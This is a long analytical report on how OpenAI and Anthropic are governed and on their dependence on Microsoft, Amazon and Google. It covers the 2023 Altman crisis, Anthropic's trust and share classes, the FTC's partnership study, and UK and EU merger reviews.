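The employees had reasons of their own to want Altman back. Many were loyal to him, and the board never explained to them in detail why it had dismissed him. They also stood to lose money, because the dismissal put a planned sale of their shares in doubt. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of the shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation at the start of the year.

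These motives could have produced a revolt without Microsoft's help, and the timing suggests that they had started to. Employees and investors were already demanding Altman's return on Saturday, before Nadella had offered anyone a job. Employees who did not want to work at Microsoft could still use the offer as a threat, and Business Insider reported the following month that there were many of them.

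The employees, however, threatened to resign en masse only after Nadella's announcement, and their letter cited Microsoft's assurance. The evidence is consistent with the employees supplying the motive and Microsoft making their threat credible. It can't show whether the board would have held out if Microsoft had offered nothing. In that case, Altman might have raised money for a new company within weeks, or the staff might have accepted Shear once the share sale was safe. The directors faced pressure from the employees and Microsoft at the same time, so even their recollections could not cleanly separate the two.

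OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and nobody overturned their decision in court or outvoted them. They reversed it because the company could not function without its staff. A company that relies on its board to act against the wishes of managers and investors also needs employees who will keep working after the board does so.

### Microsoft's observer and the joint safety board

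Microsoft's first concern afterwards was to avoid another shock. "Surprises are bad," Nadella told Bloomberg on 20 November, as Jones (2023) reported in Fortune. He indicated that he wanted changes to OpenAI's governance but did not say whether Microsoft would seek board seats. On 29 November OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. An observer can attend meetings and see confidential papers, so with an observer in place Microsoft would probably have learned of a plan to dismiss Altman before the vote, but it could not have blocked the dismissal.

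Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, after about seven months. It told OpenAI in a letter that the new board had made significant progress and that an observer was no longer necessary. Competition authorities were examining the partnership by then, and they could easily have cited the seat as evidence of Microsoft's influence. OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with important partners and investors. Microsoft lost a formal source of information but kept the cloud contract, the licence and its share of future profits. These had given it influence in November 2023, when it had no observer.

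OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review the most capable models before either company released them. In principle, each company could object to the other's releases. OpenAI could object, for example, if Microsoft wanted to put an unready model into its search engine.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India that contained the then-unreleased GPT-4, without the safety board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model. It later confirmed that some of them had used an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had approved them only afterwards. The main facts are fairly secure, because Microsoft admitted them against its own interest and after a denial. The tests were small, and nobody has shown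 that they harmed users.

Microsoft could run the tests because it had the model on its own machines. OpenAI had no technical way to stop the tests, so the review worked only if Microsoft's product teams asked for approval first.

OpenAI's own directors were poorly informed about the process, and their trouble finding out what OpenAI and Microsoft were doing with OpenAI's most powerful model contributed to the crisis. *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, reports that the outside directors learned of the India test when an employee stopped one of them after a long board meeting. It also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features, but when Toner asked for the documents, she found approval for only one. Toner later gave Altman's inaccurate statements about safety processes as one of the reasons for dismissing him.

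### Votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI by early 2021, set up an ordinary company with shareholders. Unlike OpenAI, it had no profit cap and no charity in charge. To protect the mission, they relied on the company's legal form, non-voting shares for its largest partners, and a trust that elects directors.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company under Delaware law whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In practice, this legal form makes it hard for shareholders to sue directors for turning down a profitable but dangerous project, but it does little to make directors turn one down. Only shareholders, not the public, can go to court to enforce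 the balance. Anthropic conceded in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the legal form alone does not make directors accountable to anyone but shareholders.

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had warned that the company's duty to the public might lead some investors to pay less for the stock, but any such discount did not prevent a record sale. The 17 November version of the prospectus (Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) provides for five classes of shares.

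| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters | None |
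| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | None |

Amazon and Google's lack of votes makes little difference while the founders agree with one another, because nobody outside the founders' company can win a general shareholder vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two situations in which not having votes would matter. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, who then decide the result. The share also disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their company for 90 days.

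In either situation a large partner with ordinary shares could be very powerful. By Lichtenberg's account, each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven together have about 1.7 billion, or roughly 10 percent of the company. Amazon's contract would let it own up to 12 percent. With that many voting shares, it could outvote all seven founders once their special share was gone. Class N shares prevent this because they carry no votes until the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

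### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic created Class T stock for them in 2023, when it closed a large funding round. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, explains that the trustees would elect a gradually increasing number of directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy.

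If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could advise against it but not forbid it. To stop the release, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with others who would vote against it. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous analysis by loops (2026), the company charter before the share sale entitled the trust to advance notice of some decisions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The notice would give trustees time to act through the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the German version of a Wall Street Journal report, goes further, describing the trust as able to stop company decisions.

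The trust first had a majority on the board in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, asked whether Anthropic had kept its promise of such a majority and answered "Kinda". A month after Narasimhan's appointment, one of the trust's four directors resigned, and by early October the trustees had not replaced him. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. As loops notes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. He could therefore have won any vote that divided the board along those lines. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat, so their delay suggests that they did not expect such a conflict.

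### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust, it called the design experimental. It included what it described as failsafe provisions, which allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic did not publish the percentages.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mainly criticizes the power of a supermajority of shareholders to abolish the trust. It argues that Anthropic has never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders dislike. The trust may avoid provoking shareholders because they can abolish it, in which case it would fail without a vote. The seriousness of the problem depends on the size of the supermajority required. At 60 percent, a few large investors might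 be enough to abolish the trust, while at 95 percent almost any sizeable group could protect it. An academic paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, but also noted that investors have the power to terminate it.

Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told *Time* in 2024 that Amazon and Google had no voting shares and that their stakes would not count towards the supermajority needed to abolish the trust. If so, the cloud providers could not have abolished it themselves, though they might have persuaded investors who could.

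The 2026 prospectus gave insiders more of the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On this reading, the same kind of coalition that defeated OpenAI's board by threatening to resign could defeat Anthropic's trustees by voting. Amazon and Google would have no part in the decision. But the founders have a lot of money at stake. At the expected price of $70 to $78 a share, each founder's holding was worth about $18 billion, and each would keep several billion dollars even after giving away the 80 percent they have pledged. The trustees have no such stake, which is why the trust was created.

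Anthropic defends the founders' role by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", a phrase from the prospectus quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. It says the rules for amending the structure keep "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". There is a real case for that flexibility, because nobody has run a company like Anthropic under a trust like this one, and a structure that nobody could change would be dangerous too if trustees who choose their own successors turned out to be incompetent. The prospectus also describes some protections for the period after the founders. Directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. Once the founders' share had gone, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile group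 of shareholders could not replace all the directors they elect in one year.

Some critics doubt that the trustees would use their power even if nobody could take it away. In October 2026 the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz thinks they look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". They can hire experts, and judging whether managers are honest may matter more than knowing how to train a model, since OpenAI's directors complained mainly about candour. But trustees who cannot assess a technical risk themselves will depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell them.

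Anthropic could settle some of these doubts by publishing more. In October loops called on it to release the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might bind the trust to choose directors in a particular way. The company has begun an annual *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary from the trustees. The commentary is useful, but it can't replace the text of the agreements. Even the agreements wouldn't show how the trustees would behave in a serious dispute, and there is no public record of the trust's directors overruling Anthropic's managers on a question of safety.

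### Influence through supply

Critics of the cloud partnerships argue that a provider doesn't need votes to influence a lab. Microsoft had none in November 2023, and it still affected the outcome of OpenAI's board crisis. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's obligations to buy computing at $895.4 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. The total includes commitments to companies besides the three big cloud providers, and Anthropic expects to grow, but a board considering a long pause in releasing models would have to ask how the company would pay.

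Funding that a lab has not yet received can also influence its board. Google may tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, as Rijo reported from the exhibits to the prospectus. If a cautious decision reduced revenue, Anthropic might miss a target, and the directors would know this when they voted, even if Google did not object. The FTC examined such deals and found that some partners also have contractual rights to be consulted.

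Anthropic's reply about voting shares does not address any of this. Its better defence is that it buys from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with one another, so a provider that tried to use its position to pressure Anthropic might lose business to the other two. OpenAI in 2023 depended on a single provider, which could offer its staff new jobs, chips and continued access to the models. Competition among the providers protects Anthropic least when chips are scarce, because the others may have no spare capacity. It also works only against pressure from one provider. If Anthropic's directors decided to slow down, all three would lose sales, and none would have an obvious reason to help.

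## What compelled documents showed about dependence, 2024 to January 2025

Until 2024, outsiders had little evidence besides press releases and leaks of how far the labs depended on their cloud providers. In January of that year the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide their partnership agreements and related internal documents. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and in January 2025 the commissioners voted 5–0 to let their staff publish the results.

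The orders covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships Amazon and Google each had with Anthropic. They required the companies to explain why they had made the deals and how far each provider could influence the lab's decisions about products, prices and staff. The companies also had to provide any analysis senior managers had received of how the deals affected competition.

FTC staff did not say whether any company had acted illegally. They also did not try to measure the effect on competition, which would have required evidence from rivals and customers too. Because the law protects the companies' trade secrets, staff left out most names and blacked out many passages. They usually wrote that "at least one" partnership or "multiple" partnerships contained a term, where "multiple" can only mean two or three.

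This is good evidence that such terms exist, because it comes from the contracts and from executives' messages to one another. But without the labs' names, readers can't tell whether one lab accepted all the harshest terms or each lab accepted a few. That matters because the same contractual right would have constrained OpenAI, which had one cloud provider, more than Anthropic, which had two.

### Consultation and parity

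At least one partnership let the provider's senior executives advise their counterparts at the lab, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of the lab's important decisions. Staff noted that companies had used these rights to varying degrees. Although advance notice isn't a veto, it gives a provider time to make a better offer or raise objections before the lab signs with another supplier.

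Microsoft and OpenAI also had a personal tie through Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who sat on both boards for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. At least some of the companies had considered that a provider might one day buy its partner outright, though others were less enthusiastic about the idea.

Parity terms had a more direct effect on the labs' business. One provider listed the kinds of parity it had sought from its partner: access to new models at the same time as other sellers, which it called its "core ask", and equal features, prices, marketing and pay for salespeople. A parity term kept at least one lab from launching models first on its own API or reserving substantially better models for customers who bought from it directly.

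Suppose a customer would pay $100 for a new model, either directly from the lab or through the provider's marketplace, and the provider keeps $20 of each marketplace sale. The lab earns $20 more from a direct sale, so it has a reason to attract customers to its own service by releasing models there first. The parity term prevents these early releases, which protects the provider's $20. The term may also delay a launch if the provider's cloud isn't ready.

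The provider can reasonably reply that few businesses would build software on a marketplace that always got new models late. Parity made the marketplace worth using, and the lab gained sales there that it might not have won alone. But multiple partnerships also restricted the lab from giving other cloud companies some of the same benefits.

### What the providers learned from the labs

Multiple partnerships gave the provider access to some of the lab's core technology, sometimes with the right to test or sell it. One provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. Another document warned that by waiting for in-house models to mature, "we risk not participating in developing the necessary IP". Early in one partnership, the provider hoped the lab would share "pretraining algorithmic insights", or techniques for the first and usually most expensive stage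 of training.

Executives at one provider, however, agreed that also paying to develop their own models would mean spending twice. A provider that stops building models will depend on the lab for as long as its customers want AI, whereas one that uses the lab only until its own models are ready is preparing to compete with it.

At least one partnership let the companies place employees inside each other's teams, where they could spend most of their time. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. Microsoft's 2023 agreement with OpenAI fits this description, since it let Microsoft put 20 engineers in the lab. Engineers who have worked on a model learn which methods failed and how to fix problems that nobody has written down.

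At least one provider could also see weekly revenue trends and news about its partner lab's customers, and at least one contract required a lab to share financial and performance data. Investors normally receive financial reports, but they don't usually also sell a competing product and supply the company's main input. A provider that does can see which of the lab's products are selling, and it may know how badly the lab needs more computing before they negotiate the price.

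Cloud providers also get information from their marketplaces. At least one provider tracked how often customers used its own models compared with other companies' models, and used the data to make business decisions. Any lab that sold through the same marketplace was exposed to this, even if it had never signed a partnership.

At least one provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Training a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers can cost much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. The provider thought the data could "accelerate our development efforts". Staff did not say that the plan broke the contract or that the provider carried it out. One company in the study wrote of the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research.

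Chip design is the clearest case in which both sides gained. Anthropic worked with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design company, on Trainium, a chip for training AI models. The lab gets hardware suited to its models, and the provider gets a demanding test customer whose advice improves chips it can also rent to others. One participant in the study estimated that joint design had improved the chips' performance for their price. At least one provider also wanted to ensure that a major lab didn't train only on a competitor's chips. Providers also learned early what kind of data centres AI would need, which one provider compared to having a crystal ball.

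Executives often write these documents to win approval for a deal and may overstate what their company will learn. The staff described many plans and hopes but did not report that any provider had used a partner's methods or outputs to build a successful rival model.

Even so, this information changes the provider's position in each of the four outcomes. If the lab fails, the provider keeps the chip designs and whatever its engineers have learned. If the lab becomes very profitable or builds AGI, knowing how the lab did it could be worth more to the provider than a capped share of the profits.

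### Circular spending

According to press reports that FTC staff collected, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, not counting any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion investment. Google had invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with it, more than Google had invested. OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft was also in the billions.

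At least one provider said publicly that its investments and cloud contracts were separate and that different teams negotiated them. The internal documents suggest that multiple companies linked the two. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Both accounts could be accurate, since separate teams can negotiate two contracts that senior executives consider together.

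A provider that expects a lab to spend much of the investment on its cloud takes a smaller risk than the headline figure suggests. Suppose a provider invests $1 billion in a lab, and the lab spends $800 million of it on the provider's cloud over two years. To serve the lab, the provider spends $500 million on machines and $100 million on power and staff. The lab then goes bankrupt and its shares become worthless. The provider's loss depends on whether anyone else wants the machines.

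| Provider's money, in $ millions | Other customers want the machines | Demand for computing has collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the lab | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Cloud payments from the lab | +800 | +800 |
| Machines, power and staff | −600 | −600 |
| Later income from the machines, after running costs | +400 | +50 |
| Result | −400 | −750 |

An outside investor that invested the same $1 billion but sold the lab nothing would lose all of it. The provider would lose less in both cases, and much less if it could find new customers.

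The provider that planned to resell or reuse a failed lab's capacity expected to recover at least what it had spent on equipment, and it called default "improbable". This plan protects the provider better against one lab's bad management than against an industry-wide slump, when businesses would have stopped paying for AI and new customers would be hard to find.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a critical paper on the AI business, argues that circular spending also removes the usual discipline on costs. An ordinary investor worries when a company spends too much, but a cloud provider collects the spending as revenue, and the larger models that result can justify a higher valuation when the lab next raises money. The point about revenue is sound, since in the example the provider makes $200 million on its sales to the lab, while an outside shareholder makes nothing from them.

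The paper goes too far when it says that the provider itself declares the valuation. Thrive Capital sold OpenAI no computing but was ready to lead a purchase of OpenAI's shares in 2023, and public investors set a price for Anthropic's shares in November 2026. A provider that pays too much for the shares it buys can also lose hundreds of millions of dollars, as the table shows.

Money can also pass between a provider and its customer through other companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that begins with Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 helped found an investment firm called MGX, MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI buys its computing partly from Microsoft. Looking at one contract at a time can miss this kind of financial connection, although the links don't prove that Microsoft's own money came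 back to it, since MGX also has other money.

### The cost of leaving

A lab's contract can make changing providers expensive or impossible. Anthropic's September 2023 agreement with Amazon reportedly required it to spend $4 billion over five years. If Anthropic had moved all its work elsewhere after two years, it might have paid twice for the same computing. OpenAI could not move while Microsoft was its exclusive provider. FTC staff suspected that labs accepted longer commitments than they otherwise would have because these came packaged with investment and scarce chips. The staff could not tell whether a lab could have obtained the money and chips without the other terms.

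Changing providers can also take technical work, because software written for one kind of chip may not run on another. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips, and Amazon's equivalent, Neuron, works only with Amazon's. Many clouds offer Nvidia's chips, so a lab that uses them can change providers and keep much of its software. A lab that has adapted its models to Amazon's Trainium chips has to change chips as well if it leaves, because Amazon rents Trainium only through its own cloud. The lab may also have to pay to move its data out.

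OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure in July 2019. To show how long the move took, staff cited a change to the public code for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. An engineer had labelled the change "move to azure" in December 2020, 17 months after the agreement. This is weak evidence because OpenAI may have moved its important systems long before anyone updated the code for an old model. Nobody outside the companies knows what a full move would cost today.

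The usual worry about such costs is the hold-up problem, in which a company makes an investment that is valuable only if it keeps dealing with one partner. The partner can then demand better terms, because the company would lose its investment by leaving.

Suppose two providers each offer a lab the same computing for $1 billion. The lab chooses one and adapts its software to that provider's chips. When the contract ends, the second provider still offers $1 billion, but moving would now cost the lab $300 million in engineering and delay. The first provider can therefore charge almost $1.3 billion before the lab would do better by leaving. A lab that foresees this may refuse to adapt its software, even if doing so would make its models cheaper to run.

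Owning shares in the lab only slightly reduces the provider's temptation to overcharge it. If the provider owns 20 percent and overcharges by $250 million, the value of its stake might fall by about $50 million, leaving it $200 million better off. A long contract with fixed prices protects the lab better while it lasts, but labs keep needing more computing than they have ordered, so they often have to renegotiate before it ends. Even small price changes matter, because data centres are probably the labs' largest cost, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026).

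The provider can also face a hold-up problem. In 2020, Microsoft built a supercomputer to train OpenAI's models, which it ranked among the five most powerful publicly disclosed. Once Microsoft had paid for the machine, OpenAI could in principle have threatened to leave unless Microsoft lowered its prices. Exclusivity and minimum payments protect a provider from this, so they aren't necessarily signs that it plans to exploit the lab.

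Each side's exposure depends on how easily it could replace the other. The provider that expected to resell its spare capacity evidently thought it could replace its lab easily. A lab in the middle of training a model could not replace its provider so quickly while other providers had waiting lists of several months. This imbalance favours the provider but would shrink if chips became plentiful.

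FTC staff described the switching costs without using the term "hold-up", and they did not report a case in which a provider had used those costs to raise a lab's prices. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a study of the data centre industry, found that big cloud companies were known to offer AI labs very competitive prices, even if this meant making no profit at first. A company might do this because it planned to raise prices once its customers could no longer leave, or because it was competing hard for important customers. Prices from 2023 and 2024 are consistent with both explanations.

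### Scholars on the labs' reliance on large technology companies

Some critics see the partnerships as part of a wider dependence on large technology companies. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wrote in 2023 that "there is no AI without Big Tech", citing the largest companies' advantages in data, computing power and geopolitics. In *Big AI* (2024), van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari set out to test this idea against what Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell.

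One study collected the public documentation for 852 cloud products in January 2023 and traced how often each product's pages referred to the others. Almost half of Google's product pages mentioned AI or machine learning, as did 37 percent of Microsoft's and 9 percent of Amazon's. Each company offered the machines, the models and a marketplace for finished applications, so a customer could do everything in one place. All three also gave AI startups free credits, training and technical advice. A startup that builds its product on one cloud's free credits may find it expensive to leave when they run out.

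The study shows how thoroughly the providers had connected their products, but it can't show how many customers felt trapped, because documentation describes what a company would like people to use together. The argument also fits small startups better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which spend enough to negotiate their own terms and employ many engineers who can write their own tools. Van der Vlist and colleagues add that the cloud providers themselves depend on other companies, above all Nvidia, which then had more than 80 percent of the market for the graphics chips that most AI developers used.

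Cen and colleagues provide more recent evidence on the industry's concentration. They searched the web for reports about 36 model developers and used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 documents, dated November 2022 to October 2026. They found the greatest concentration in computing and hardware, where the network contains 740 companies but is as concentrated as one of about 18 companies that each have the same number of relationships. For AI models, the equivalent number is about 28 companies, out of 1,204.

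The numbers support the claim that a lab has fewer suppliers to choose from for computing than for most other things it needs. But they count each company's relationships, so a small contract counts as much as an enormous one. The concentration in computing reflects Nvidia's position as well as the cloud providers'.

In the same data, documents from all 48 months describe an investment link between Microsoft and OpenAI. Google and Anthropic appear together in 44 months, most of which include both investment and supply. This suggests that the partnerships have lasted, but it doesn't show that new money arrived every month, because the dates are those of the documents. A 2025 article about Microsoft's 2023 investment, for example, counts towards 2025. The data also lacks private agreements, so the documents the FTC obtained by order remain useful even though they are older and cover only three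 partnerships.

By 2026 the labs had more suppliers, and customers had more models to choose from. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) accepts that this makes the market easier to enter but argues that developers still depend on advanced chips, very large clouds and established sales channels.

### What the labs received

The labs signed these contracts because they got a lot in return. At least one company in the study believed that only a few developers could build models much larger than those of the time, and that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way to get enough computing power. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft gave it exclusive use of a supercomputer that it could hardly have paid for in 2020.

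Some of the labs' discounts were much larger than those the providers advertised. For comparison, Google publicly offered about 56 percent off certain AI machines to customers who committed to three years. Staff could not say whether other large customers had privately negotiated equally good terms, so it isn't clear how much of the labs' discounts came from the partnerships and how much from the size of their orders.

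Engineers from both sides also met regularly to solve problems that were holding up the labs' work. Other customers may have to pay extra for this level of support. *Compute at Scale* explains that such help is valuable because running a large group of AI chips takes practical knowledge that exists mainly inside the big cloud companies.

The labs also wanted access to the providers' business customers. According to one document, a lab intended to prioritize the cloud marketplaces over its own service. Parity between the two would have been a small concession for that lab, because it would have launched on the marketplaces promptly anyway. At least one lab also sought training data from its provider's products, so data did not flow only to the providers.

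Some of these benefits disadvantaged smaller developers. One provider complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using too many of its scarce chips, and that the discounts encouraged "hoarding behavior". In 2023 a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. The partnerships probably strengthened OpenAI and Anthropic against competitors that had no such partner, even if they reduced the two companies' freedom.

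FTC staff thought the benefits did not remove the concern about lock-in, since a lab may gain from a deal even if it had very few companies to choose from. This is right, but showing that a partnership left a lab worse off would require comparing it with what the lab could have obtained elsewhere, and the study did not collect offers the labs had turned down.

### The partial dissents

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it published the study, drew a stronger conclusion from it than her staff had. She said in the FTC's press release that the study showed how partnerships with big technology companies "can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs", and expose sensitive information.

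Two of the five commissioners objected to this kind of conclusion, though both had voted to publish the report and praised its new details about the contracts. They dissented from its fifth section, in which staff discussed how the partnerships might affect access to chips and talent, the cost of switching, and the use of confidential information. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called this section speculation. He wrote that the study, which had taken less than a year and covered three partnerships, was too limited to support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the partnerships themselves. He advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

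His objection is strong where staff wrote about what the partnerships might do to competition, a question they had admitted the study could not fully answer. It is a weaker reason to skip the section, which contains some of the most useful facts, including the provider's difficulty in serving startups, the chips that customers can rent from only one cloud, and the remark about cloning.

Ferguson thought the partnerships could be harmful, and he wanted the FTC to make sure that the largest technology companies did not use control of AI developers to "blunt any potential competitive threats". He also thought AI might be the greatest challenge those companies had faced since becoming dominant, and he feared that hasty regulation would protect them from it.

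In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) agreed with him about the fifth section but wrote that the report "leaves no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI products and markets. She suggested that a future study might look at whether contracts between these companies contain design requirements that restrict what users can say, which the 2024 orders had not covered.

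Ferguson became chair of the FTC three days after the report came out, when Donald Trump took office. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025), an article from a US law firm, said the report's significance remained uncertain because the new administration's emphasis on AI innovation and global dominance appeared to be changing the agency's priorities.

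## How competition authorities and courts have treated the partnerships, 2023 to 2026

FTC staff could study the partnerships without ruling on them, but merger authorities in Britain and the European Union had to decide each case, starting with whether they had the power to review the deal. In all five partnership cases they closed in 2024 and early 2025, they decided that they did not, so they never assessed whether the deals harmed competition.

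### Why merger law fits the partnerships badly

Merger control works best when one company buys another on a known date. The authority compares competition with and without the purchase, and it can block the deal or attach conditions. A partnership fits this process less well because it combines a minority stake with a supply contract. A small stake usually gives little control, and supply contracts are routine, but together they can give the cloud provider a lot of influence over the lab. That influence can grow for years without the provider buying another share.

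British law recognises three levels of control. The lowest, *material influence*, is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, for instance by vetoing a plan. The next, *de facto control*, is the ability to determine that policy in practice. The highest, a *controlling interest*, is normally a majority of the votes. An investor that moves up a level can trigger a new review, according to the law firm Macfarlanes.

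A deal must also be large enough for the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, to review it. In 2024 the target needed more than £70 million in UK turnover, or the two companies together had to account for at least 25 percent of the UK supply of some product or service. The CMA normally has four months to act after a deal is completed or becomes public.

EU merger law sets a higher bar than British law, which can reach a provider that has only material influence over a lab. The EU's merger regulation requires control, defined as the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a company. The power to block a company's budget or business plan can amount to control, but vetoes that only protect an investor's money don't. A European Commission spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that officials first had to find "a change of control on a lasting basis".

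US authorities can challenge even a minority investment if it may substantially lessen competition, but they rely on companies to notify them of large deals in advance. None of the three big partnerships required this notice at first. *Cloud service-AI partnerships*, by Weber and Levesque, explains that Microsoft's investment did not amount to control of OpenAI, which was also exempt as a nonprofit, and that Google and Amazon bought convertible notes from Anthropic, a kind of debt that needs no notice until it turns into shares. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, accused the cloud companies of structuring the deals to avoid notification.

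### Mistral and Anthropic

The CMA's first and easiest decision concerned Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, a French AI lab. Microsoft had invested €15 million in bonds that would convert into less than 1 percent of Mistral's shares. Mistral bought most of its computing elsewhere and could sell its models through other clouds. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) found that Microsoft did not have material influence over Mistral, so the CMA had no jurisdiction.

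They also explained that a computing contract could give a provider material influence only if the lab depended on the provider, for example because the contract was exclusive or restricted how the lab sold its technology. This was useful because the CMA had until then tested the limits of material influence mainly in cases involving minority shareholdings, according to the law firm Weil.

Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic was a more serious candidate for merger review, because Amazon could advise Anthropic's managers on important business questions and was entitled to hear first about any potential change of control, so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* leaves open whether these rights and the supply contract gave Amazon material influence. The CMA had no jurisdiction either way, because Anthropic's UK turnover was not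 above £70 million and the two companies' combined UK share of supply was below 25 percent.

Google's partnership with Anthropic failed the same turnover test, but this time the CMA also ruled on influence. In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), it found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares had no votes, it had no right to a board seat, and Anthropic's main cloud provider was Amazon. Google could consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had similar rights and might have different interests. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact between them, but it was mostly technical.

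This supports Anthropic's argument that having several suppliers protects it from any one of them. But the decision covers the 2024 contracts, which were much smaller than those Anthropic signed later. It also shows that an authority may know little about such deals. Google had held some of its rights under a side letter since October 2022, but the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon.

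Anthropic's UK turnover is now high enough to meet the turnover test. Parliament raised the threshold to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic would exceed that if only 1 percent of its revenue for the first half of 2026 came from Britain. A cloud provider that gained material influence over Anthropic today would probably face a review in Britain.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA opened its case on Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, because Microsoft's part in Sam Altman's return as CEO suggested that Microsoft might have gained control of OpenAI. Fifteen months later, the CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but could not set OpenAI's commercial policy.

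The CMA could have reviewed the partnership if Microsoft had recently acquired material influence over OpenAI, but Microsoft acknowledged that it had held that influence since 2019. The CMA had not investigated then because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. When Microsoft invested $10 billion in January 2023, the CMA examined the new agreements and decided they had not changed the level of control. By the end of that year, only a rise to de facto control could have brought the partnership under merger law. A provider can therefore gain material influence over a lab too small to attract regulators' attention, then later invest ten times as much without crossing another legal threshold.

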